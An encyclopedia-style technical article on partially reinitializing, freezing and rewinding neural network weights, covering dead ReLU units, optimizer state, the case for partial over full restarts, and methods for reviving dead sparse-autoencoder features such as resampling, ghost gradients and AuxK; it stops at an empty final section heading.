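# Partial reinitialization and selective freezing of neural network components during training

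## Resetting, freezing and rewinding: the basic operations

Partial reinitialization means pausing a neural network's training, giving some of its weights new starting values, and then resuming. The other weights keep their current values. It is often combined with freezing, which holds chosen weights fixed while the rest of the network trains, and rewinding, which returns weights to values they had earlier in the same run. *Partial Reinitialisation for Optimisers* (2015) tried the idea under that name on Boltzmann machines, an older family of networks. Researchers have since applied versions of it to image classifiers, game-playing agents and sparse autoencoders, which are models for finding interpretable structure inside a larger model.

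Partial reinitialization is based on the hope that a partly trained network has both good and bad parts, and that starting over would waste the good ones. It only helps if there is some way to tell them apart, and the obvious tests give conflicting results.

### A network with four hidden units

A unit takes a list of inputs $x$, multiplies each by an incoming weight, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total $z$ through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise:

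$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Units side by side form a layer, and each unit's outgoing weights carry its output $h$ to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

The example network has two inputs, one hidden layer of four ReLU units, and one output. All biases are zero. The inputs are pixel brightnesses, so they are never negative. The table shows what happens on the input (0.5, 1.0) when the correct answer is 1.

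| Unit | Incoming weights | $z$ | $h$ | Outgoing weight | Gradient, incoming | Gradient, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | (−0.33, −0.65) | −0.39 |
| B | (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 | (0.16, 0.33) | −0.46 |
| C | (1.0, −0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (−0.16, −0.33) | −0.13 |
| D | (−0.6, −0.4) | −0.7 | 0 | −0.8 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The network's output $\hat{y}$ is 0.6 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.35. The loss is a number for how wrong that is; here it is half the squared error, about 0.21. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient, over and over, on many examples. Writing $a_j$ for the outgoing weight of unit $j$, the gradients are

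$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (\hat{y}-y)\; a_j\; \mathbf{1}[z_j>0]\; x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = (\hat{y}-y)\; h_j$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[z_j>0]$ equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Unit D has only negative weights and never gets a negative input, so its $z$ is never above zero. (*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) uses this case to explain the problem.) Slightly changing D's incoming weights doesn't change the output, so their gradient is zero. Its outgoing weight multiplies a constant zero, so its gradient is zero too. No training example will ever update D. Unit C is also inactive when the first pixel is much darker than the second, but other inputs still give it a gradient.

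*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive and stays that way. In a deeper network, an inactive neuron may not stay inactive, because its inputs can come from another layer that is also training, and a change in that layer could reactivate it. Reports differ on how often this happens. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes ReLU units as often inactive at some point in training but rarely inactive for all of it. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that units that became dormant in agents learning Atari games mostly stayed dormant, and that removing them did not hurt the agent's score.

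### Starting values and different solutions

Training begins from small random weights, and a reset applies this random initialization again. The randomness matters because two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that the standard training algorithm combines random initialization with gradient descent but applies the initialization only once.

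The solution a network reaches depends on its starting weights. Some of this dependence is trivial, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Four hidden units therefore give 24 orderings of a single solution. But runs also differ in ways that reordering does not explain so easily. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partially trained a network, copied it, added a small disturbance to one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A clear barrier means that the copies have settled in separate low-loss regions, or basins. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. This sensitivity faded quickly, but larger disturbances could still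 separate networks after ordinary training noise no longer could. A reset is a large disturbance, so it can plausibly send a network to a different solution long after the early phase of training.

### Optimizer state

Most modern training does not use the raw gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

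$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat{m} = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $t$ counts the steps so far. Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small at first without the division by the terms in $t$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 0.9 and 0.999 as common values for $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. The optimizer state consists of $m$, $v$ and $t$.

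The optimizer's state affects what a network learns next, even when the weights are the same. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) swapped one running average at a time between paired networks that shared an ancestor but had different training histories. Swapping $m$ barely changed how the networks responded over the next ten updates. Swapping $v$ reversed the sign of the difference between the two histories, from +0.0324 to −0.0141.

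Old averages can also be wrong. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) studied Atari agents whose training target changes at regular intervals. The cosine similarity between $m$ and the current gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.389 over twelve games just before a change and −0.002 just after. Clearing the optimizer state at each change often improved the scores.

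### The common procedure

Almost every method in this area runs through the same steps. Score the components, choose some of them, give those new values, decide what to do with their outgoing weights and optimizer state, and decide how to treat everything else. Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the central step as

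$$w \leftarrow (1-s)\odot w + s \odot \eta$$

where $s$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to reset and a 0 for each weight to keep, $\eta$ holds fresh random values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The methods they compare differ in the mask. It can pick weights at random, pick the smallest ones, stick to one subset chosen before training, or cover only the last layers. Some methods have no sharp boundary between reset and kept. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, therefore allow any function of the old weights and fresh ones, which also takes in a method that shrinks every weight to 0.4 of its value and adds a tenth of a fresh initialization.

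Any reasonable score would select unit D for resetting. Suppose its fresh incoming weights are (0.4, 0.1), so that it outputs 0.3 on the example input. If its old outgoing weight of −0.8 stays in place, the network's output immediately drops from 0.35 to 0.11, further from the correct answer. Sokar and colleagues avoid this by setting the outgoing weights to zero. The output then stays at 0.35, and D can still learn because its outgoing weight now has a gradient of −0.195. Once that weight moves off zero, the incoming weights get gradients too. This method leaves the output unchanged only if the unit was silent before the reset. Resetting unit C the same way would remove its contribution and lower the output to 0.25.

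Clearing the optimizer's running averages for D changes little, because they have already decayed to nearly zero, but the step counter matters. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) describes a scheme in which a reinitialized slice of a weight array keeps the whole array's counter, so Adam's bias correction is missing while the slice's averages are new. With the usual decay rates, D's first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate, whereas resetting the counter as well would make it equal to the learning rate. Under a steady gradient, the multiple passes 6 within ten steps.

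A newly reset unit has outgoing weights of zero and contributes nothing, so a rule that resets the least useful units would immediately pick it again. Dohare and colleagues therefore exempt new units from resetting for a set number of updates, for example 100.

As for the rest of the network, the simplest choice is to let it go on training. The alternative is to freeze it. *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018) gives the plain definition: split the weights into two sets, treat one set as constants, and train the other as usual. A zero gradient does not achieve this. AdamW, a variant of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

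$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha\, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

If a weight's gradient suddenly becomes zero, $m$ fades by only a tenth per step, so the weight coasts on for a total distance of about nine times its last update. The shrinking never stops at all. Freezing a weight properly means leaving it out of the optimizer's update. (Shrinking will not rescue unit D, incidentally. Its weights move toward zero but stay negative.)

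Rewinding uses the same mask equation, with saved earlier values in place of $\eta$. It also requires choosing whether to restore the optimizer's old averages, keep the current ones or start from zero. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) shows the loss getting worse after reloading saved weights under RMSProp, an optimizer that keeps only the squared-gradient average.

### Sparse autoencoders

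A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, so the four-unit picture carries over. Its input is an activation vector $x$, the list of numbers that some layer of another model produces for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the following form, here in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

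$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature's incoming weights are a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and its outgoing weights are a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder vector. The decoder vectors form the dictionary, which usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

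In this ReLU-with-L1 version, the first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms and needs tuning.

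The TopK version drops the L1 penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})$ and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly. It also avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking the value of every active feature.

A ReLU feature can die in the same way as unit D. With TopK, a feature can also die because it never ranks among the top $k$, even if it has a positive score on many inputs, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) explains. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of features dead when they took no countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues cannot apply the fix for unit D exactly, because they hold every decoder vector at length one and so cannot set it to zero. Their resampling method instead gives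 new features small encoder weights so that they activate weakly.

### Four meanings of "not converged"

The rule of resetting components that have not converged and keeping those that have is ambiguous, because "not converged" can mean that a component is never active, has low utility, is still changing, or does not recur when training starts from another seed. A component can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

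Whether a feature counts as "never active" depends on how long one waits. Bricken and colleagues look for features with no activity over 12,500 training steps, about 102 million activation vectors. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mark a feature as dead after 20 batches without activity, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens would count as alive under the longest of these windows and almost certainly as dead under the shortest. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features near that frequency, hardly any of them interpretable, and called them de facto dead. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1, regardless of its activity.

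Utility is an estimate of how much a component currently contributes. A dead unit scores zero, but so does a unit that has just been given new incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, even though it may soon become useful.

"Still changing" is closest to what the word means in optimization, where it describes weights that have not settled. By this test, unit D looks settled because its weights have not changed in thousands of steps, and a rule that freezes whatever has stopped changing would freeze it.

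Recurrence across seeds is the only one of the four that takes more than one run to check. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, and in one case, with 131,000 features, just 30% of the features were shared. Longer training does not make all features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if at most 5% of other runs contain a close match, and in their main setting the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Unstable features were still active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction.

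The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda contributed a replication to the paper by Bricken and colleagues, in which more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rarely active features had the same encoder direction, which appeared again with other random seeds. Nanda could not work out what it represented.

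## Why a partial restart can beat a full restart

When training ends in a poor solution, the simplest remedy is to retrain several times from new random weights and keep the best result. A partial restart can do better because it is much easier to find good parts of a network one at a time than all at once.

### Ten independent components

Suppose a network has ten components, and training makes each one good or bad independently with equal probability. A full restart retrains all ten from scratch. The chance that they all come out good is $(1/2)^{10}$, so success takes 1,024 tries on average.

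Now suppose a test identifies the bad components, and each round redraws only those. After $t$ rounds, any given component is still bad with probability $2^{-t}$. The average number of rounds until all ten are good is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big[1-(1-2^{-t})^{10}\Big]\approx 4.7$$

Counted in single-component draws, the partial method needs 20 and full restarts need 10,240. With twenty components, the partial method needs about one more round, while full restarts need over a million tries.

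A partial restart can work without testing each component separately. If only the total number of good components is visible, one can repeatedly redraw a random component and undo the change whenever the total falls. This takes about 45 redraws on average.

The best size for a reset depends on how good the current solution is. For example, a solution might have ten components, each with a 50% chance of being good when redrawn. If nine are already good, redrawing one at random makes all ten good 1 time in 20. Redrawing five at random does so 1 time in 64, and redrawing all ten does so 1 time in 1,024. But if only two are good, redrawing all ten gives a better solution about 95% of the time.

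Numbers like 1,024 also arise in real problems, such as fitting a Gaussian mixture model. The model treats data as coming from $M$ bell-shaped clusters, and fitting it means finding their centers. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), places its initial centers at random data points and improves them step by step. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) constructs mixtures on which EM fails with probability at least $1-e^{-cM}$ for some constant $c$, even with unlimited data. The number of restarts needed therefore grows exponentially with $M$. The clusters in these mixtures form two widely separated groups, each of which splits into two smaller groups, and so on. If both groups start with at least one center but one has too many, EM never moves the extra centers across the gap. By the recursion in the paper's proof, the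 chance of a good start is at most about 1 in 4,700 for 32 clusters and 1 in 44 million for 64.

### When the test makes mistakes

A perfect test is a lot to ask for. Suppose that a draw is good with probability $p$, that the test passes every good component but also passes a bad one with probability $a$, and that training then freezes whatever passed. The process redraws a component until something passes, so the component ends up good with probability

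$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $a=0.1$ this is 0.91, so all ten components are good only about 39% of the time. Further rounds can't help, because there is nothing left to redraw. Getting all ten right 90% of the time would require an error rate of about 1%.

A smaller share of components end up good when good draws are rare. With $p=0.1$ and the same 10% error rate, only 53% are good, since most of the candidates are bad. Wrongly rejecting good components also lowers the share, because every extra draw is another chance to accept a bad one. If the test also rejects half of the good draws, the earlier 0.91 falls to 0.83.

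The 39% ceiling comes from the freezing as much as from the test. If components can be retested and the test's mistakes are independent between rounds, the next round catches a bad component that the test wrongly passed nine times out of ten. Systematic mistakes, such as passing the dead unit D because its weights have stopped changing, would recur every round.

### Components that depend on each other

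In clustering, unlike in the toy example, whether a component is good often depends on the other components. *The k-means-u\* algorithm* (2017) illustrates this with 36 clusters and 36 centers that start at random data points. K-means, a simpler relative of EM, leaves many clusters with one center each, but some with two or three and some with none. When two centers share a cluster, neither is in a bad place, but one is surplus. *A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022) describes a repair that looks for a cluster with surplus centers and a center that covers several clusters, then moves one of the surplus centers next to the center that covers several. Testing each center in isolation could not reveal that move.

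Physicists have studied the same difficulty in spin glasses, which are systems of spins, each +1 or −1, with random couplings between pairs. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. *From local to global ground states in Ising spin glasses* (Zintchenko, Hastings and Troyer, 2014) begins with two groups of $N_1$ and $N_2$ spins that have no couplings between them. With all the other spins fixed, a search can solve the groups separately, trying $2^{N_1}+2^{N_2}$ arrangements instead of $2^{N_1+N_2}$. For two groups of ten spins, that is 2,048 instead of 1,048,576. Couplings between the groups undermine this saving, because the best arrangement of one group then depends on the other.

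Zintchenko and colleagues also describe, in effect, a perfect test for freezing. The test is to try every possible setting of the spins on a patch's boundary and see whether the spin in the middle always has the same best value. If it does, it can safely be fixed permanently, whatever happens elsewhere. On two-dimensional lattices, a weaker external field on the individual spins requires a larger patch. With no field, the test never succeeds for a single spin, because flipping every spin in the system leaves the energy unchanged. Neural networks have a similar symmetry because hidden units can be swapped, so what a unit should compute depends on what the others already compute.

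Coupling doesn't always ruin a local search. In *The Physics of Local Optimization in Complex Disordered Systems* (2025), solving spin glasses piece by piece quickly came close to the global optimum, except near criticality, the point of a phase transition, where distant spins become correlated. It also helps to choose the groups well. Zintchenko and colleagues grow a group $G$ by adding whichever spin $i$ has the largest

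$$W_i=\sum_{j\in G}|J_{ij}|-\sum_{j\notin G}|J_{ij}|$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between spins $i$ and $j$. This favors spins with strong ties inside the group and weak ties outside it. Optimizing such groups in turn took fewer steps than simulated annealing (a standard random search) on the whole system, and the advantage grew with the size of the problem.

### The 2015 algorithm

Zintchenko, Hastings and Troyer, with two colleagues, then extended the idea to machine learning in *Partial Reinitialisation for Optimisers*. The basic step is to save the current solution, give $k$ of its variables new random values, run the ordinary optimizer, and return to the saved solution if the cost has risen. Nobody has to judge which parts of the solution are good, because the method decides what to keep by comparing total cost, as in the 45-redraw version of the toy example. The other variables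 need not be frozen, so they can adjust to the new values.

The full algorithm nests these steps. When resets of $k_1$ variables stop helping, it resets a larger set of $k_2$ variables, then makes many $k_1$-sized resets before comparing the result with the saved solution. Above that come sets of $k_3$ variables, and so on up to a full restart. The number of tries $M$ to make at each size follows from

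$$M>\left\lceil\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

If each reset had at least an $\epsilon$ chance of improving the solution, the probability of $M$ failures in a row would be below $\delta$. For $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, $M$ is about 300. The reset counts multiply across levels, so three levels with 300 resets each would require 27 million runs of the optimizer.

The experiments used only one level below a full restart, with the variables chosen at random and the size and number of resets tuned by hand.

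| Problem | Size | Each partial reset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model (a model of sequences) learning a random string | 128 bits, 128 hidden states | 8 variables | Better fit in much less time |
| k-means clustering | 7,500 points, 50 clusters | 1 center | Full restarts ahead at first, partial resets ahead later |
| k-medoids clustering (each center must be a data point) | 900 face images, 121 clusters | 1 center | As for k-means, and eventually better than affinity propagation, a rival method |
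| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 8 visible and 10 hidden units | Each weight or bias with 10% probability | 58 resets matched 1,000 full restarts |

The early lead of full restarts in clustering is what the toy example predicts for solutions with few good parts.

The Boltzmann machine result is the most striking of the four, but also the most fragile. The machine had to learn four binary patterns from 100 noisy examples, and the figure of 58 resets against 1,000 comes from training without regularization (a penalty on large weights). With a regularization coefficient of 0.01, the difference between the two strategies shrank to about 0.01%, which *Partial Reinitialisation for Optimisers* acknowledges could come from noise in the training method. The difference shrank because strong regularization simplifies the problem until, in the limit, there is only one optimum and no restart can find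 a better one. The machine also had just 98 weights and biases, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

### How much to reset

Partial restarts have been used for longer outside machine learning, where they are called iterated local search. *Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, says that full restarts break down on large problems because the results cluster at a fixed percentage above the minimum of the objective function. The same thing happens in the toy example with 1,000 components instead of ten. Nearly every full restart gives between 450 and 550 good components, so waiting for a lucky draw is hopeless.

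Small resets also take less computation, since the optimizer has less to repair. Lourenço and colleagues ran both strategies for two minutes on a route-planning problem with 5,915 cities, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip. The program that restarted from random routes completed 34 searches. The other program, which cut the current route in four places, reconnected the pieces and searched again, completed 8,820. Its routes were 0.66% longer than the optimum on average, compared with 6.90% for random restarts.

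A reset can be too small, though. The same chapter tests the problem of assigning items to locations at the lowest cost. On one instance with 30 items, moving three at a time gave a mean cost of 2.51, against 0.77 for full restarts and 0.0 for moving three quarters of the items. The small resets got stuck because the program always returned to the best solution so far. When it instead continued from every new solution, better or worse, they also reached 0.0.

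*Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* (Sun, Alkhouri and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a gradient-based optimizer. One task is to find the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two directly connected. When the optimizer gets stuck, the program sets a random share of the variables to zero, runs the optimizer again, and keeps the result only if it is better. On sparse graphs with 3,000 nodes, it found sets of 197.5 nodes on average, compared with 162.9 for an earlier method that used full restarts.

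That comparison overstates the benefit of partial resets, because the earlier method also optimizes a different objective. With only fresh starts, the new program still found 184.8 nodes, so partial resets account for a bit over a third of the gap. The 10% that worked for the Boltzmann machine is clearly not a general rule. Here the best share to reset was 60%. Resetting 10% gave 181.9 nodes, which is worse than no partial resets, and resetting 90% gave 184.8. On a second problem, dividing a graph's nodes into two sets with as many edges as possible between them, the best share was 80%.

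### Steering away from earlier solutions

Min (2020), in *Persistent Neurons*, takes nearly the opposite approach. The method keeps no part of an earlier solution and treats it only as a place to avoid. Every run starts from the same initial weights, and the loss includes a penalty for resembling any previous result:

$$L_n(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\sum_{l}\frac{\big|\Theta_k^{l\,\top}\theta^{l}\big|}{\lVert\Theta_k^{l}\rVert^2}$$

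Here $\theta^l$ denotes the current weights of layer $l$, and $\Theta_k^l$ that layer's weights at the end of run $k$. The penalty is zero when the two are orthogonal.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to fit a curve. Most of 100 random restarts reached the same bad fit, two straight lines joined at a kink, with a loss of about 4.2. The best restart reached 0.33, while a series of one ordinary run and 99 penalized runs reached 0.10. The $p$ from the toy example was tiny here, so drawing again from the same distribution was a poor way to find a better solution.

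The gains on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were modest. Test accuracy rose from 72.60% to 73.22% for LeNet-5, an early image network, and from 91.94% to 92.18% for the newer ResNet-18. These figures compare the best of several penalized runs with a single ordinary run. Picking the best of several ordinary runs would probably have raised accuracy too.

Pushing away from a whole solution makes sense when the solution is bad throughout, like the kinked fit. When nine components out of ten are good, it is wasteful because it means pushing away from those nine as well.

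### What the argument needs

A partial restart can only be the better choice if the parts are separable enough that a good one stays good while its neighbors change. It also requires a reliable way to tell which parts are good, especially if training will freeze them. Comparing the total loss before and after a reset avoids judging individual parts, but each comparison requires another run of the optimizer, which takes little compute for k-means and a lot for a large network.

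Finally, a redraw needs a real chance of being better than what it replaces. Dead features in a sparse autoencoder are the easy case, since replacing them loses nothing and resampling gives them extra draws. Features that change from seed to seed are harder because some may have no stable version to find, in which case $p$ is zero and no number of redraws will help.

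## How dead dictionary features and codebook entries are resampled

Removing a dead feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't harm its reconstructions, so the difficulty is finding a good replacement. Random values are unlikely to provide one. In a layer of 512 neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, a random decoder vector explains on average 1/512, or about 0.2%, of the squared length of any given activation vector. Resampling makes a useful replacement more likely by copying the new feature from an input that the SAE currently reconstructs badly.

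### The 2023 procedure

Bricken and colleagues train for one million steps, each on 8,192 activation vectors. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identify every feature that has not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. The long window protects features that activate rarely. It covers only half the gap between checks, so a feature reset at step 25,000 has until step 37,500 to become useful before inactivity counts in the next check.

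The program then computes the loss on 819,200 random inputs, as many as in 100 training steps. A large pool matters because two features that start from the same input would remain copies of each other. Each dead feature draws input $i$ with a probability proportional to the square of its loss $L_i$:

$$p_i=\frac{L_i^2}{\sum_j L_j^2}$$

For three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 3, the squares are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. The table compares the resulting probabilities with two simpler rules.

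| Loss | Proportional to loss | Proportional to squared loss | Always the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 64% | 100% |

Always choosing the worst-reconstructed input would make all the dead features copies of one another. Sampling inputs by squared loss favors badly reconstructed ones but keeps some variety. Two features can still get the same input, but not often. If 10,000 dead features were resampled from 819,200 equally likely inputs, about 61 pairs would match.

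This rule favors long vectors. Suppose the SAE fails to reconstruct 10% of the squared length of a vector of length 10, giving a squared error of 10. A vector of length 1 that the SAE fails to reconstruct at all has a squared error of 1. Because the rule weights each input by the square of this error, the shorter vector is 100 times less likely to be selected. Gao and colleagues remove this bias by scaling every input to length one before training.

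The new decoder vector is the chosen input, scaled to length one. All decoder vectors must have the same length because otherwise training could reduce the L1 penalty by pairing tiny activations with long decoder vectors.

The new encoder vector points the same way, but its length is 0.2 times the average for live features, which stops the new feature from overshooting. Suppose live encoder vectors have an average length of one, all biases are zero, and the live features supply 70% of the chosen input $x$. The squared error on $x$ is then 9% of its squared length. The new feature adds another 20% of $x$, which cuts the error to 1%. A full-length encoder vector would add 100% of $x$, for a total of 170%, and raise the error to 49%.

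Resampling resets the encoder bias to zero because a dead feature's old bias may be negative enough to keep it inactive even on the input it was meant to capture. With a zero bias, however, the feature responds at least faintly to any input that has a positive dot product with its encoder vector, which would be about half of all inputs if their directions were random. One such feature does little harm, but the harm could accumulate if thousands start at once.

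Finally, the program resets Adam's state for every weight and bias it has changed, so that old gradients don't affect the new feature's updates. As with unit D, this probably makes little difference after such a long period of inactivity. It would matter more with a shorter window, or if the program also replaced live features.

If Adam's step counter isn't reset, the new feature's first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate, as in the example of unit D. A common precaution is a learning-rate warmup after each resampling, in which the program cuts the learning rate to a tenth and raises it back to normal over about a thousand steps. This reduces the first update to about a third of the normal learning rate. The live features also learn more slowly during the warmup, but four warmups take only 4,000 of a million steps.

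### Benefits and side effects

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features in the frequency range where almost all features were interpretable. It did better than both no resampling and resetting dead features to ordinary random weights. They suggest that resampling gives the network more chances to find promising directions, which is the argument for partial restarts in general.

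They don't say how large these gains were. They also ran no rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time), because they had adopted their changes at different stages of the project and the changes could interact. They offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead, so it is unclear whether the squared loss and the factor of 0.2 matter much, or whether nearly any method that starts from real inputs would do as well.

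The method still caused sudden spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. The spikes probably come partly from many new features responding faintly at once. If so, frequent resampling would disturb the network again before it had recovered.

All four checks fall within the first tenth of training, so features that die later stay dead. Longer training killed more of the very rarely active features, so some of them die after the last check.

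Resampling limited the number of dead features in a later comparison on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues applied it four times per run to their baseline ReLU models, which generally ended up with no more dead features than the group's own TopK models.

The procedure copies the whole input, including the part that live features already explain. For example, if the SAE reconstructs an input of (1, 1) as (1, 0.2), the residual, or missing part, is (0, 0.8), and the ideal new decoder vector is (0, 1). Resampling instead produces the normalized input, (0.71, 0.71), which training then has to rotate toward (0, 1). Later gradient-based methods aim dead features directly at the residual.

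### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, introduced ghost gradients. This method keeps a dead feature's weights and adds a term to the loss that can bring the feature back to life:

1. Compute the residual as usual.
2. Run the SAE again using only the dead features, here those silent for two million tokens, with an exponential in place of the ReLU.
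3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual, rescale it to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

The gradient calculation treats both scaling factors as constants. The exponential matters because it is positive and has a positive slope everywhere.

Suppose there is one dead feature, its score before the activation function is −3, and its decoder vector points exactly along a residual of length 0.8. A ReLU would output zero and pass back no gradient. The exponential outputs 0.05, which the third step scales up to 0.4. The squared error is $(0.8-0.4)^2=0.16$, and its gradient with respect to the score is

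$$2\,(0.4-0.8)\times 0.4=-0.32$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score rises toward zero. The last step multiplies the gradient by four because the ordinary reconstruction loss is 0.64. A feature with a score of −30 would get the same gradient, since the scaling cancels the size of the exponential. Because the output is kept shorter than the residual, a well-aligned feature can always reduce the error by growing.

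In Anthropic's first results, SAEs trained with ghost gradients had few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The second pass roughly doubled the compute. But very large SAEs could easily have more than half their features dead even with resampling, which means training more than two features for each live one. In that case, a smaller SAE with ghost gradients takes less compute to get the same number of live features.

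In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every feature as dead for an initial period of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic also said ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. It said it did not fully understand when or why they helped.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tried to replicate the method and found that it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the additional loss by the proportion of dead features made the method competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

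The third step may explain why the correction helps. The combined output always has the same length relative to the residual, however many dead features produce it. If a thousand equally active dead features point the same way, each gets a thousandth of the push that a lone dead feature would get. The last dead features in a large SAE therefore get a very large push as training revives the others. Multiplying by the proportion of dead features cancels this effect. The bug may have helped for a similar reason, because the push on each feature is tiny when every feature counts as dead.

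By March 2024, Anthropic had fixed other bugs, changed its training method, and no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements. It added notes to both ghost-gradient write-ups saying that its views had changed.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues developed a simpler version for TopK SAEs, which they call AuxK. It flags features that have been silent for some period, typically 10 million tokens. At each step, it takes the flagged features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the residual $e=x-\hat{x}$. If $\hat{e}$ is their attempt, the total loss is

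$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

AuxK doesn't need the exponential, because a dead TopK feature can still have a usable score. It adds only about 10% to the compute, since the encoder has already calculated every feature's score. Training was not very sensitive to the exact number of features or to the coefficient of 1/32. At large scale, the second term rarely became undefined, and when it did, the program set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

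In the largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, 7% of the features were dead, or about 1.1 million. Without countermeasures, up to 90% were dead, though that figure comes from tests with two million features on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to the combination of AuxK and starting each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector.

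AuxK and ghost gradients move a dead feature a little at each step, which avoids the abrupt change that resampling makes. However, the feature has to start from the weights it had when it died, and AuxK cannot revive every dead feature.

### Training recipes since 2024

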